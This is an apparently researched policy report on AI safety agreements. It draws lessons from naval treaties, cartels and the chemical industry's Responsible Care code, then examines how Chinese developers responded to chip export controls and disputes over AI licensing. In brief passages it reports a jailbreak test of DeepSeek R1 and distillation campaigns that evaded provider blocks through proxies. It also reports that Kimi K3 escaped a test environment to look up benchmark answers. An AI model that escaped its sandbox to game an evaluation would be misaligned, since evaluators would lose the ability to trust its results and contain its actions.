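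In talks in London in autumn 1934, Japanese delegates proposed replacing the Washington treaty's ratios with one upper limit for all the main naval powers. The United States and Britain refused, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, and one member's notice ended it for everyone, so all the signatories were free of it after 31 December 1936.

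Japan then began the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*, each of about 64,000 tons, well above the old treaty limit of 35,000. Designers had started work on them in 1934, but the shipyard didn't lay *Yamato*'s keel until November 1937. The treaties had also restrained the United States, which was richer than Japan and responded with large building programmes in 1938 and 1940. In late 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American fleet, the ratio Japan had long wanted, but Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to about 30 percent by 1944.

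In the repeated-agreement formula, Japan overestimated *p*, its payoff after the others responded. The mistake is understandable if Japanese leaders were comparing fleets. The United States hadn't built all the ships it was allowed, so Japan's fleet was closer to parity than the ratios implied, but the American economy was several times larger than Japan's. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its models were nearly as good as the leader's but it had far less compute for the race that would follow.

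The battleship ratio was probably one cause of Japan's exit from the Washington treaty. Japan had complained about the ratio long before it left, and in 1934 it demanded equal limits. But it had kept to the ratio for over a decade despite resenting it. By 1934 opponents of the treaties controlled the navy, and the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 had made a clash with the United States more likely. The comparison with France and Italy suggests that the ratio wasn't enough by itself. Both had much lower limits than Japan, and France disliked being ranked level with Italy. Both refused the 1930 limits on cruisers and other smaller warships, but neither gave notice to end the Washington treaty.

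### Cheating by members who stayed

Japan also broke the limits while it was still a member. It declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons each, although they were considerably heavier. Their designers had planned for larger guns, which the navy installed after the treaties expired. Italy built heavy cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by well over 1,000 tons.

Other evasions were lawful. The Washington treaty didn't count aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to stay under that limit. The London treaty then closed the loophole. Japan also built naval auxiliary ships that its shipyards could later convert into carriers.

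The cheating was modest compared with the shipbuilding that followed Japan's exit. Inspectors weighing every cruiser would have caught some breaches, but they couldn't have prevented the exit, because Japan had a legal right to leave. To keep Japan in, the other members would have had to offer terms it preferred to an arms race. In 1934 its navy wanted equality, which they were unwilling to grant.

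### How cartels break up

Cartels give a larger sample of agreements between companies. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of cartels and found that they last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, while others survive for more than a decade.

Levenstein and Suslow conclude that new competitors and changes in economic conditions threaten cartels more than secret cheating does. Cheating, which the repeated-agreement formula is mainly about, does break up some cartels. When conditions change, members have to renegotiate their shares and often can't agree. In the case studies, such bargaining problems affected nearly every cartel and ended about a quarter of the periods of collusion. Some price wars that look like punishment for cheating are part of a dispute over shares. The cartels that lasted tended to have an organisation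 that could adjust the terms.

This is consistent with the bargaining and cartel models, in which the most dangerous member is one whose capabilities have outgrown the share the agreement gives it. Fixed terms would be especially risky in AI, where a company's relative position can change within months. An agreement could instead recalculate each member's obligations every six months, using a formula chosen before anyone knew who would be ahead.

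In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a statistical study of recent international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a compensation scheme were less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, for example, a company that had sold more than its share had to buy from one that had sold less. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This second result is hard to interpret, because cartels already in trouble have more cheating to punish. It is still a reason not to rely on *p* alone, since a threat that the formula treats as a deterrent may in practice start a fight that ends the agreement.

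Whether a member can leave and stay out depends on what it can do on its own. Zaire stopped selling its diamonds through the cartel run by De Beers in 1981. De Beers flooded the market with similar stones, the price of Zaire's diamonds fell sharply, and Zaire returned in 1983. Australia's Argyle mine left in 1996 and didn't come back. It produced a very large volume of small, cheap stones and had its own customers among India's diamond cutters, which made it much harder to punish. Both wanted better terms from the cartel, so the strength of the grievance doesn't explain the different results.

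A member can also leave without doing the others much harm. Angola quit the oil exporters' organisation OPEC at the end of 2023, after the group set Angola's 2024 production target at 1.11 million barrels a day instead of the 1.18 million the country wanted. Angola's output had been falling for years, so it had little spare oil to undercut the others. A small developer might similarly complain loudly and leave a pacing agreement, but have too little compute to do anything the agreement prohibited.

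### Unhappy members and excluded entrants

An entrant outside a cartel differs from an unhappy member because it has made no promise and already benefits from the members' restraint. Suppose a cartel keeps the price of a product at £15 when it costs £10 to make. An entrant that sells 20 units outside the cartel makes a profit of £100. If it joined and accepted a quota of 12 units, it would make only £60. It may complain about the cartel, but it has good reason to want the members to keep their agreement.

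A pacing agreement would put an outside developer in the same position, because the developer would gain on the members every month they held back. It would have this incentive to stay out even without a grievance, so resolving a grievance might not persuade it to join. Membership would have to be worth more to it than staying outside, whereas a somewhat better share might be enough to keep an unhappy member.

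Existing members may not want the entrant to join, since each new member leaves less for the rest. In *Entry and Predation* (1997), Fiona Scott Morton studied how British shipping cartels treated entrants between 1879 and 1929. The cartels started price wars against some and accommodated others, and were more likely to attack entrants that were small, inexperienced or short of money. In *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (1999), Joel Podolny and Scott Morton found that the cartels were less likely to attack shipowners of high social status.

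If AI incumbents behaved like the shipping cartels, they would admit the strongest entrants, and the excluded companies would mostly be too weak to threaten an agreement. Export controls, by contrast, may exclude companies that are highly capable as well as aggrieved, because a government that wants to slow a rival country has most reason to deny chips to that country's best developers.

### A safety code without penalties

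The chemical industry's safety code, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, shortly after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. They promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. In the programme's first decade, the association didn't require outside inspections or expel members for failing to comply.

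Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required large plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined, so they could compare members with non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities and adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

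Later research partly confirms this. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covered a longer period and used statistical methods meant to correct for the kinds of company that joined. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study of industrial accidents estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 percent. The code therefore seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, though it lacked penalties in both cases.

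One likely reason is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. An AI developer may similarly keep a promise to protect its models from theft, because theft would deprive it of a valuable asset, but neglect a promise to test for misuse that would harm other people.

Bad publicity also helps explain why heavy polluters joined. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. A member could enjoy some of that protection without cleaning up its plants. In the formula, *d* was high because a member that ignored the code kept much of the benefit of belonging. Such a member also faced almost no retaliation.

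The threat of expulsion seems to improve the mix of members. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four American trade association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Programmes without explicit penalties tended to attract the more polluting companies, and a credible threat of expulsion counteracted this. In AI, the drawback is that a frontier developer expelled for breaking the rules is then free to race without any limits.

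None of these studies measures grievance. The poor performers in Responsible Care joined and remained members while doing little of what it required, and they did not need a grievance to do so. If AI developers behave the same way, far more of them will stop following a safety agreement than will resign from it.

### From cartels and warships to AI models

Price-fixing is now illegal in most countries, so members of a cartel can't enforce their agreement in court and have to meet in secret. A dissatisfied member can also report the others to the authorities and often escape punishment itself. Safety codes don't have these weaknesses, because developers can publish the terms, hire inspectors and sign enforceable contracts. A safety agreement should therefore last longer than a modern cartel with similar payoffs. It is better compared with the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's review that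 operated when price-fixing was legal. Pacing agreements are legally closer to modern cartels, because an agreement to delay products can look like a restraint of trade, as the antitrust suit over the AI slowdown illustrates.

Members of a pacing agreement would find it harder to detect a breach than the naval powers did. A battleship took about four years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés knew about, although Japan still concealed the true size of *Yamato*'s guns until after the Second World War. Outsiders can often find a data centre because it is large and needs a lot of power, but they can't easily tell whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

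The two-year notice period also protected the naval powers, because construction couldn't lawfully begin until it ended and a battleship took about four years to build. Training a frontier model takes months. A developer could use its notice period to buy chips, collect data and prepare the software, then start training on the day the agreement lapsed. A notice clause would protect the other members only if it restricted some of that preparation or gave them enough time to prepare as well.

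The surviving records exaggerate some kinds of failure. Historians have written far more about Japan's exit than about the years in which Japan resented the ratio but mostly observed it. Economists know most about the cartels that prosecutors exposed, which may have been larger, longer-lived or more quarrelsome than those nobody discovered. The evidence on Responsible Care is less skewed because the emissions data cover companies inside and outside the programme, in good years and bad, although the companies reported the figures themselves. Comparable evidence on AI would require every large developer to report the same safety measures, whether or not it had signed an agreement.

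## How developers cut off from compute have responded

Chinese AI developers are the best-documented case of a government cutting companies off from compute. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since August 2022, yet several Chinese developers have come within a few months of the leading American models. Their methods for keeping pace are fairly well known, but the effect of the controls on their safety work is harder to judge, partly because they had reasons to race before the controls existed.

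### The controls and their reversals

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The Commerce Department issued general rules covering such chips on 7 October and planned to refuse most licence applications. Nvidia then made a version of the H100 for Chinese customers, the H800, which passed data between chips more slowly. The department also restricted the H800 in October 2023, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

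The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then said in a television interview that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials were angry and told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips.

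In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. China required its companies to get approval before buying any, and Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had still sold none by spring 2026. Chinese developers could therefore blame both the U.S. and Chinese governments for their shortage.

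TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get these licences.

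### Chips as a stated constraint

In July 2024, before most people outside China had heard of DeepSeek, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. He estimated that less efficient models and training methods doubled the compute the best Chinese developers needed compared with the best foreign ones, and that poorer use of data doubled it again.

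In December 2025 DeepSeek's engineers wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing capacity might be ten to a hundred times greater than China's. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

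Liang was speaking to Chinese readers six months before the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, so he probably wasn't bargaining with Washington. His statement also came before much of the behaviour it might explain. But these are accounts of a shortage more than complaints of unfair treatment, and a company short of chips will economise whether or not it resents the government responsible.

### More efficient training

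DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. That is about one eleventh of the 30.8 million H100 hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. Most of the difference came from a design called a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, about one eleventh of Llama's 405 billion.

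The export controls probably didn't cause DeepSeek to choose a mixture-of-experts design. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2023 by the French developer Mistral, which faced no export controls. But the H800's slow connections led DeepSeek's engineers to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and to limit how many servers each piece of text could pass through. They would have had much less reason to do this with H100s.

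Efficiency has kept improving in more recent models. Moonshot, a developer based in Beijing, estimates that it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as the model's predecessor. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes this partly to a way of handling long inputs with less compute and partly to improved training and data. Moonshot published some of these methods, so American developers, who have far more chips, can use them too. Efficiency therefore helps a developer cope with scarce compute but may not help it catch up for long.

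### Domestic, rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers have also begun using domestic chips. Graylin says DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, have adapted models to run on them, and that developers have trained some models on them. Training has been harder than running finished models. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. Graylin puts Chinese chip production one or two generations behind the most advanced Western technology, but argues that the controls have sped up its development.

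Renting compute abroad was already a large business when the United States restricted it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the November rule. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and running them abroad. *No Red Flags* (2026), by the firm's analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman, notes that Chinese companies can also still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

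Other chips reach China illegally. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there, or roughly a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts including its server and cooling. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figure, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its first destination. The category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export, but Nanos and colleagues argue that average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit from Malaysia and Indonesia point to AI chips.

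These figures don't show which developers used the chips or knew where they came from. Singapore and Malaysia have opened investigations into shipments that may have gone on to China. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

### Open weights

A developer with few chips can gain users worldwide by publishing its model's weights, because other people then run the model on their own machines and the developer doesn't need compute to serve them. In Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer explain that cloud companies compete to host Chinese open-weight models, which pushes prices down towards the cost of computing.

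However, most of the reasons observers give for publishing weights are commercial. Graylin says Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside programmers to build on its models. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution observes that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to a model after publishing it. Meta released its Llama models openly while buying all the American chips it wanted, so openness alone is poor evidence that a developer is reacting to being cut off from compute.

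### The distillation dispute

Distillation has caused the sharpest argument between the American and Chinese governments. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies hid their identity behind resellers and proxies, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

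The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale and to the evasion of American companies' terms of use. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral method that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

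Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that the practice is widespread but not how much capability it adds. In a 2024 project, researchers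 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay once for an expensive answer and use it repeatedly.

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. These counts may understate how much DeepSeek benefited, since a few well-chosen requests may be more useful than many routine ones. Graylin suspects that most developers distil each other's models and that Chinese developers are easier to catch, because American companies can see who uses the models they host, while anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model unobserved. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building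 on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers also build openly on Chinese models.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 came close to the leading models on popular benchmarks but lagged well behind in hacking and mathematics. Copying selected skills through distillation would produce this pattern, but so would training the model to do well on the benchmarks. Future releases offer a better test. If American companies manage to block most distillation and the gap with the leading models then widens within a release or two, distillation was probably the main reason it had narrowed.

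Distilling a rival's model against its owner's wishes counts as racing harder in this report. It may break a contract, but the developers had made no safety agreement that forbade it.

### How far behind the controls have left them

Graylin argues against the controls by pointing out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the restrictions tightened, but the gap might have shrunk faster without them. Phenomenal World argues that either DeepSeek built R1 without restricted chips, so American chips aren't essential, or it obtained them illegally, so the controls don't work. But DeepSeek has said it used H800s, American chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

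*Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, uses patent data to measure how far the two countries' technologies had diverged in different fields. Greater separation went along with more patents in China but lower productivity among Chinese firms, which fits the idea that exclusion makes companies invent more while leaving them worse off. But the data predate the chip controls and cover many industries, so they don't show how good DeepSeek's models would have been with more chips.

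How far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones is a rough measure of what these developers can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) gives two estimates, one based on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI and the other on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures only hacking ability.

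| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's index, September 2026 | Average | About 4 months |
| Length of task | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 6–7 months |

On the general index, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But the same lag now means a larger gap in ability, because the leading models are improving faster. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

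Amazon faced no export controls, so its place in the table shows that access to chips doesn't by itself determine how good a company's open-weight models are. Yet a lag of three months probably understates how weak Chinese developers would be in an all-out race. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance and China 15 percent.

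### Safety promises and practice

Chinese developers have made safety promises despite being cut off from compute. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about risks. The commitments are voluntary and carry no real penalties, much like the early version of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

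Independent assessments suggest that practice lags behind. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how models responded to malicious requests combined with a common trick for getting around safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. DeepSeek published its own safety tests in *Nature* the same month, rating R1's safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

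CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. When the testers gave it 41 known software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so this test compares how capable the models are but not how readily they refuse.

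If a Chinese model has weak safeguards, being cut off from compute isn't necessarily the reason. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had experts grade eight developers' safety practices. DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D and Alibaba a D minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C plus. But Meta and xAI also got Ds, and they could buy as many American chips as they could afford.

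### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot then made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking as a safety measure. When it announced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking.

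On Moonshot's own test, a version of the model trained without this restriction solved 90.5 percent of the hacking tasks. The released version, K3.1 Pro, solved 81 percent, so it failed twice as many. Constantin reports that the earlier K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. The restriction also put K3.1 Pro behind an open-weight model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent.

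This is evidence against the idea that a developer shut out of the chip market will sacrifice safety whenever that helps it compete. Moonshot had lost access to the best chips, and the US government had accused it of wrongdoing twice in the preceding three months. But giving up some hacking skill probably lost Moonshot little business. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a coding test, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent, and many more customers pay for coding than for hacking. Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model to restore some of the missing skill.

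Moonshot may have had other motives. K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before K3.1 Pro's release, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malicious software or find security flaws. Moonshot must have begun filtering its training data well before then, but it may have expected such a rule.

### Western entrants short of chips or money

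Several Western entrants have also struggled to get enough compute, mainly because they couldn't afford it. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to business customers. Amazon hired the founders of Adept three months later. Adept said that continuing its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models. In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, and Character.AI began using other developers' models more.

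Others specialised or found more capital. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, stopped competing over general-purpose models in 2024 and concentrated on software that helps companies and governments use AI. Mistral rented compute, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and began building its own computing capacity. Incumbents also run short of compute. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of chips and would have to release GPT-4.5 to customers in stages.

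Some weaker Chinese developers made similar choices. 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025 and built products on DeepSeek's, while Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Selling up and specialising therefore seem to be common responses to scarcity, whatever its cause. The responses found only among Chinese developers, such as renting compute through third countries, were mostly ways around a prohibition, and the Western entrants faced no comparable one.

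The strongest Chinese developers also had fewer ways to leave the race. For instance, neither the Chinese nor the American government would readily let an American incumbent buy DeepSeek. This may be one reason, unrelated to resentment, why these developers kept racing when some Western companies in a similar position did not.

### Separating exclusion from rivalry

The Chinese developers would probably have raced even without the export controls. In 2017, five years before the first chip ban, the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The investment fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the United States restricted them. Graylin describes the Chinese companies as competing mainly with each other to survive.

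In May 2024 Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and Zhipu objected that the decision had no factual basis. In December 2025 the research nonprofit METR listed twelve companies that had published such a framework, and Zhipu wasn't among them. Mistral had made the same promise and was also missing from the list, although no government had cut it off from chips, so Zhipu's absence alone doesn't show that the blacklisting made it abandon its promise.

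The new rule on rented chips allows a better test because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. Researchers could compare developers that relied on chips abroad with those that mostly used chips at home, before and after 17 February 2027, when, according to AIAIAI.FYI, providers have to get a licence or cut off access. Suppose both groups now spend 14 days on safety tests before each release, and later the first group spends 8 days and the second 12. Pressures common to both groups would then explain 2 days of the first group's 6-day fall, and the new rule would explain the other 4. With perhaps half a dozen companies in each group, only a large effect would be convincing, and developers that expected the rule may have changed their plans before it came into force.

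That comparison would measure the whole effect of losing compute, including any effect of resentment toward the United States. China's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips could help separate resentment from scarcity. If developers that lost similar amounts of compute cut their safety work equally whichever government was responsible, scarcity would be the more likely explanation. If they cut it more after an American ban, resentment would be more plausible, although fear of further American restrictions could have the same effect.

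## How developers have responded to licensing, regulation and lost markets

Governments can limit what a developer builds by controlling its access to chips, and they can also restrict whether it releases the finished model and who may buy it. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic take its two most advanced models offline for about 18 days, excluded the company from military work, and banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. In 2025 the European Union asked developers to sign a code of practice, and some refused. Unlike the Chinese developers that lost access to chips, most of these companies could sue, lobby or bargain with the government responsible.

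### How a licence can favour incumbents

Much of the cost of getting a licence to release a model doesn't depend on the developer's size. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes experts about as long for a small company's model as for a large company's. If a licence cost $10 million per model in outside testing, security audits and legal work, two developers that each released two models a year would each pay $20 million a year, whatever their size.

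| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the licence | $4 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of the licence | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit after the licence | $3.98 billion | $0 |

The large developer loses half a percent of its profit and the small one loses all of it. The small developer could halve the cost by releasing one model a year instead of two, but its customers would then have an ageing model for longer.

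Waiting for approval has a similar effect. During a 30-day review, the large developer keeps selling its existing models. An entrant about to release its first model has nothing to sell, and if it spends $8 million a month on staff and rented compute, the review costs it $8 million on top of the fee.

A government can spare small developers by exempting models trained with little compute, but an entrant then loses its exemption just as it gets close enough to the frontier to take customers from incumbents. If the government paid for the tests out of taxes, that would remove more of the entrant's disadvantage, but the tests would still delay it.

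Officials with discretion over approval can hold up a model without showing that it failed a published test. A new entrant that doesn't know the pass mark can't prepare properly, while a company whose lobbyists see the officials every week may have a good idea of it. Officials can also use their discretion against an incumbent that has quarrelled with the government.

Regulators who need technical rules often borrow them from companies that already test their models, because few other people know how. A requirement to protect a model's weights from theft adds little work for a closed developer, which already guards them. An open-weight developer can't meet that requirement because it publishes its weights. It also can't monitor everyone who uses the model or withdraw it later. A rule can therefore exclude open-weight developers even if nobody who wrote it intended that.

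### The case for mandatory testing

Misuse of an AI model could hurt many people who never bought it, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on safety. Voluntary agreements don't solve this, because a developer can decline to join. A licensing requirement applies to every developer that wants to sell in the country, so a careful developer needn't lose customers to a careless one.

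In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Anthropic had previously supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei had thought it was too early to require more because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He changed his mind after an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, proved so good at finding security flaws that he considered it a danger to banks and infrastructure.

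His proposal has four main parts.

- A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.
- The government could block a model, but only because of those risks, and with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
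- Developers would have to protect their models' weights and promptly report serious incidents.

The threshold would spare the smallest developers, and the safeguards would limit officials' discretion. But an entrant near the frontier would still face the fixed cost, and Amodei doesn't say in the essay who would pay for the tests. He does warn that a rigid list of requirements can waste effort. He says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, and thinks minor requirements could easily take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work. This problem would be much harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy.

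A compute threshold would also miss some dangerous models, because distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with much less compute. A distilled model could fall below the threshold and still be good at hacking. In July Amodei wrote about testing all "sufficiently capable" models instead. That would cover these distilled models, but someone would first have to measure a model's capability to decide whether it needed the full tests.

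### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, alleged regulatory capture in July 2026, when officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the leading closed developers want the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, those developers or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models.

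The commercial motive is that customers who can cheaply run a nearly equal model have less reason to pay for a closed one. According to *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals and gave national security as the reason. Both companies were planning to go public. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American developers were warning of risks just as cheap Chinese models threatened their sales.

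Amodei replied in *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. In his view, forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop a hostile government or a criminal from using them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

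This reply is compatible with the *Times* report, since controls on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals without banning open models. It is harder to reconcile with the claim about repeated proposals for a ban, but that claim comes from one anonymous source and doesn't identify the companies. Anthropic's opponents have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, called the dispute a "cage fight" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

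A company can profit from a rule that also benefits everyone else, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule would burden than to look at motive alone. Limits on chips and distillation would burden Anthropic little and would weaken its competitors, so the charge of self-interest is fairly strong for those two measures. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic's models first, because they are among the most capable, but could still favour the company if regulators adopted the tests it already runs.

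Other proposals try to get the safety benefit without protecting the incumbents. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends allowing any model, Chinese or American, onto the market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute suggests requiring them, in return, to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests.

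### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

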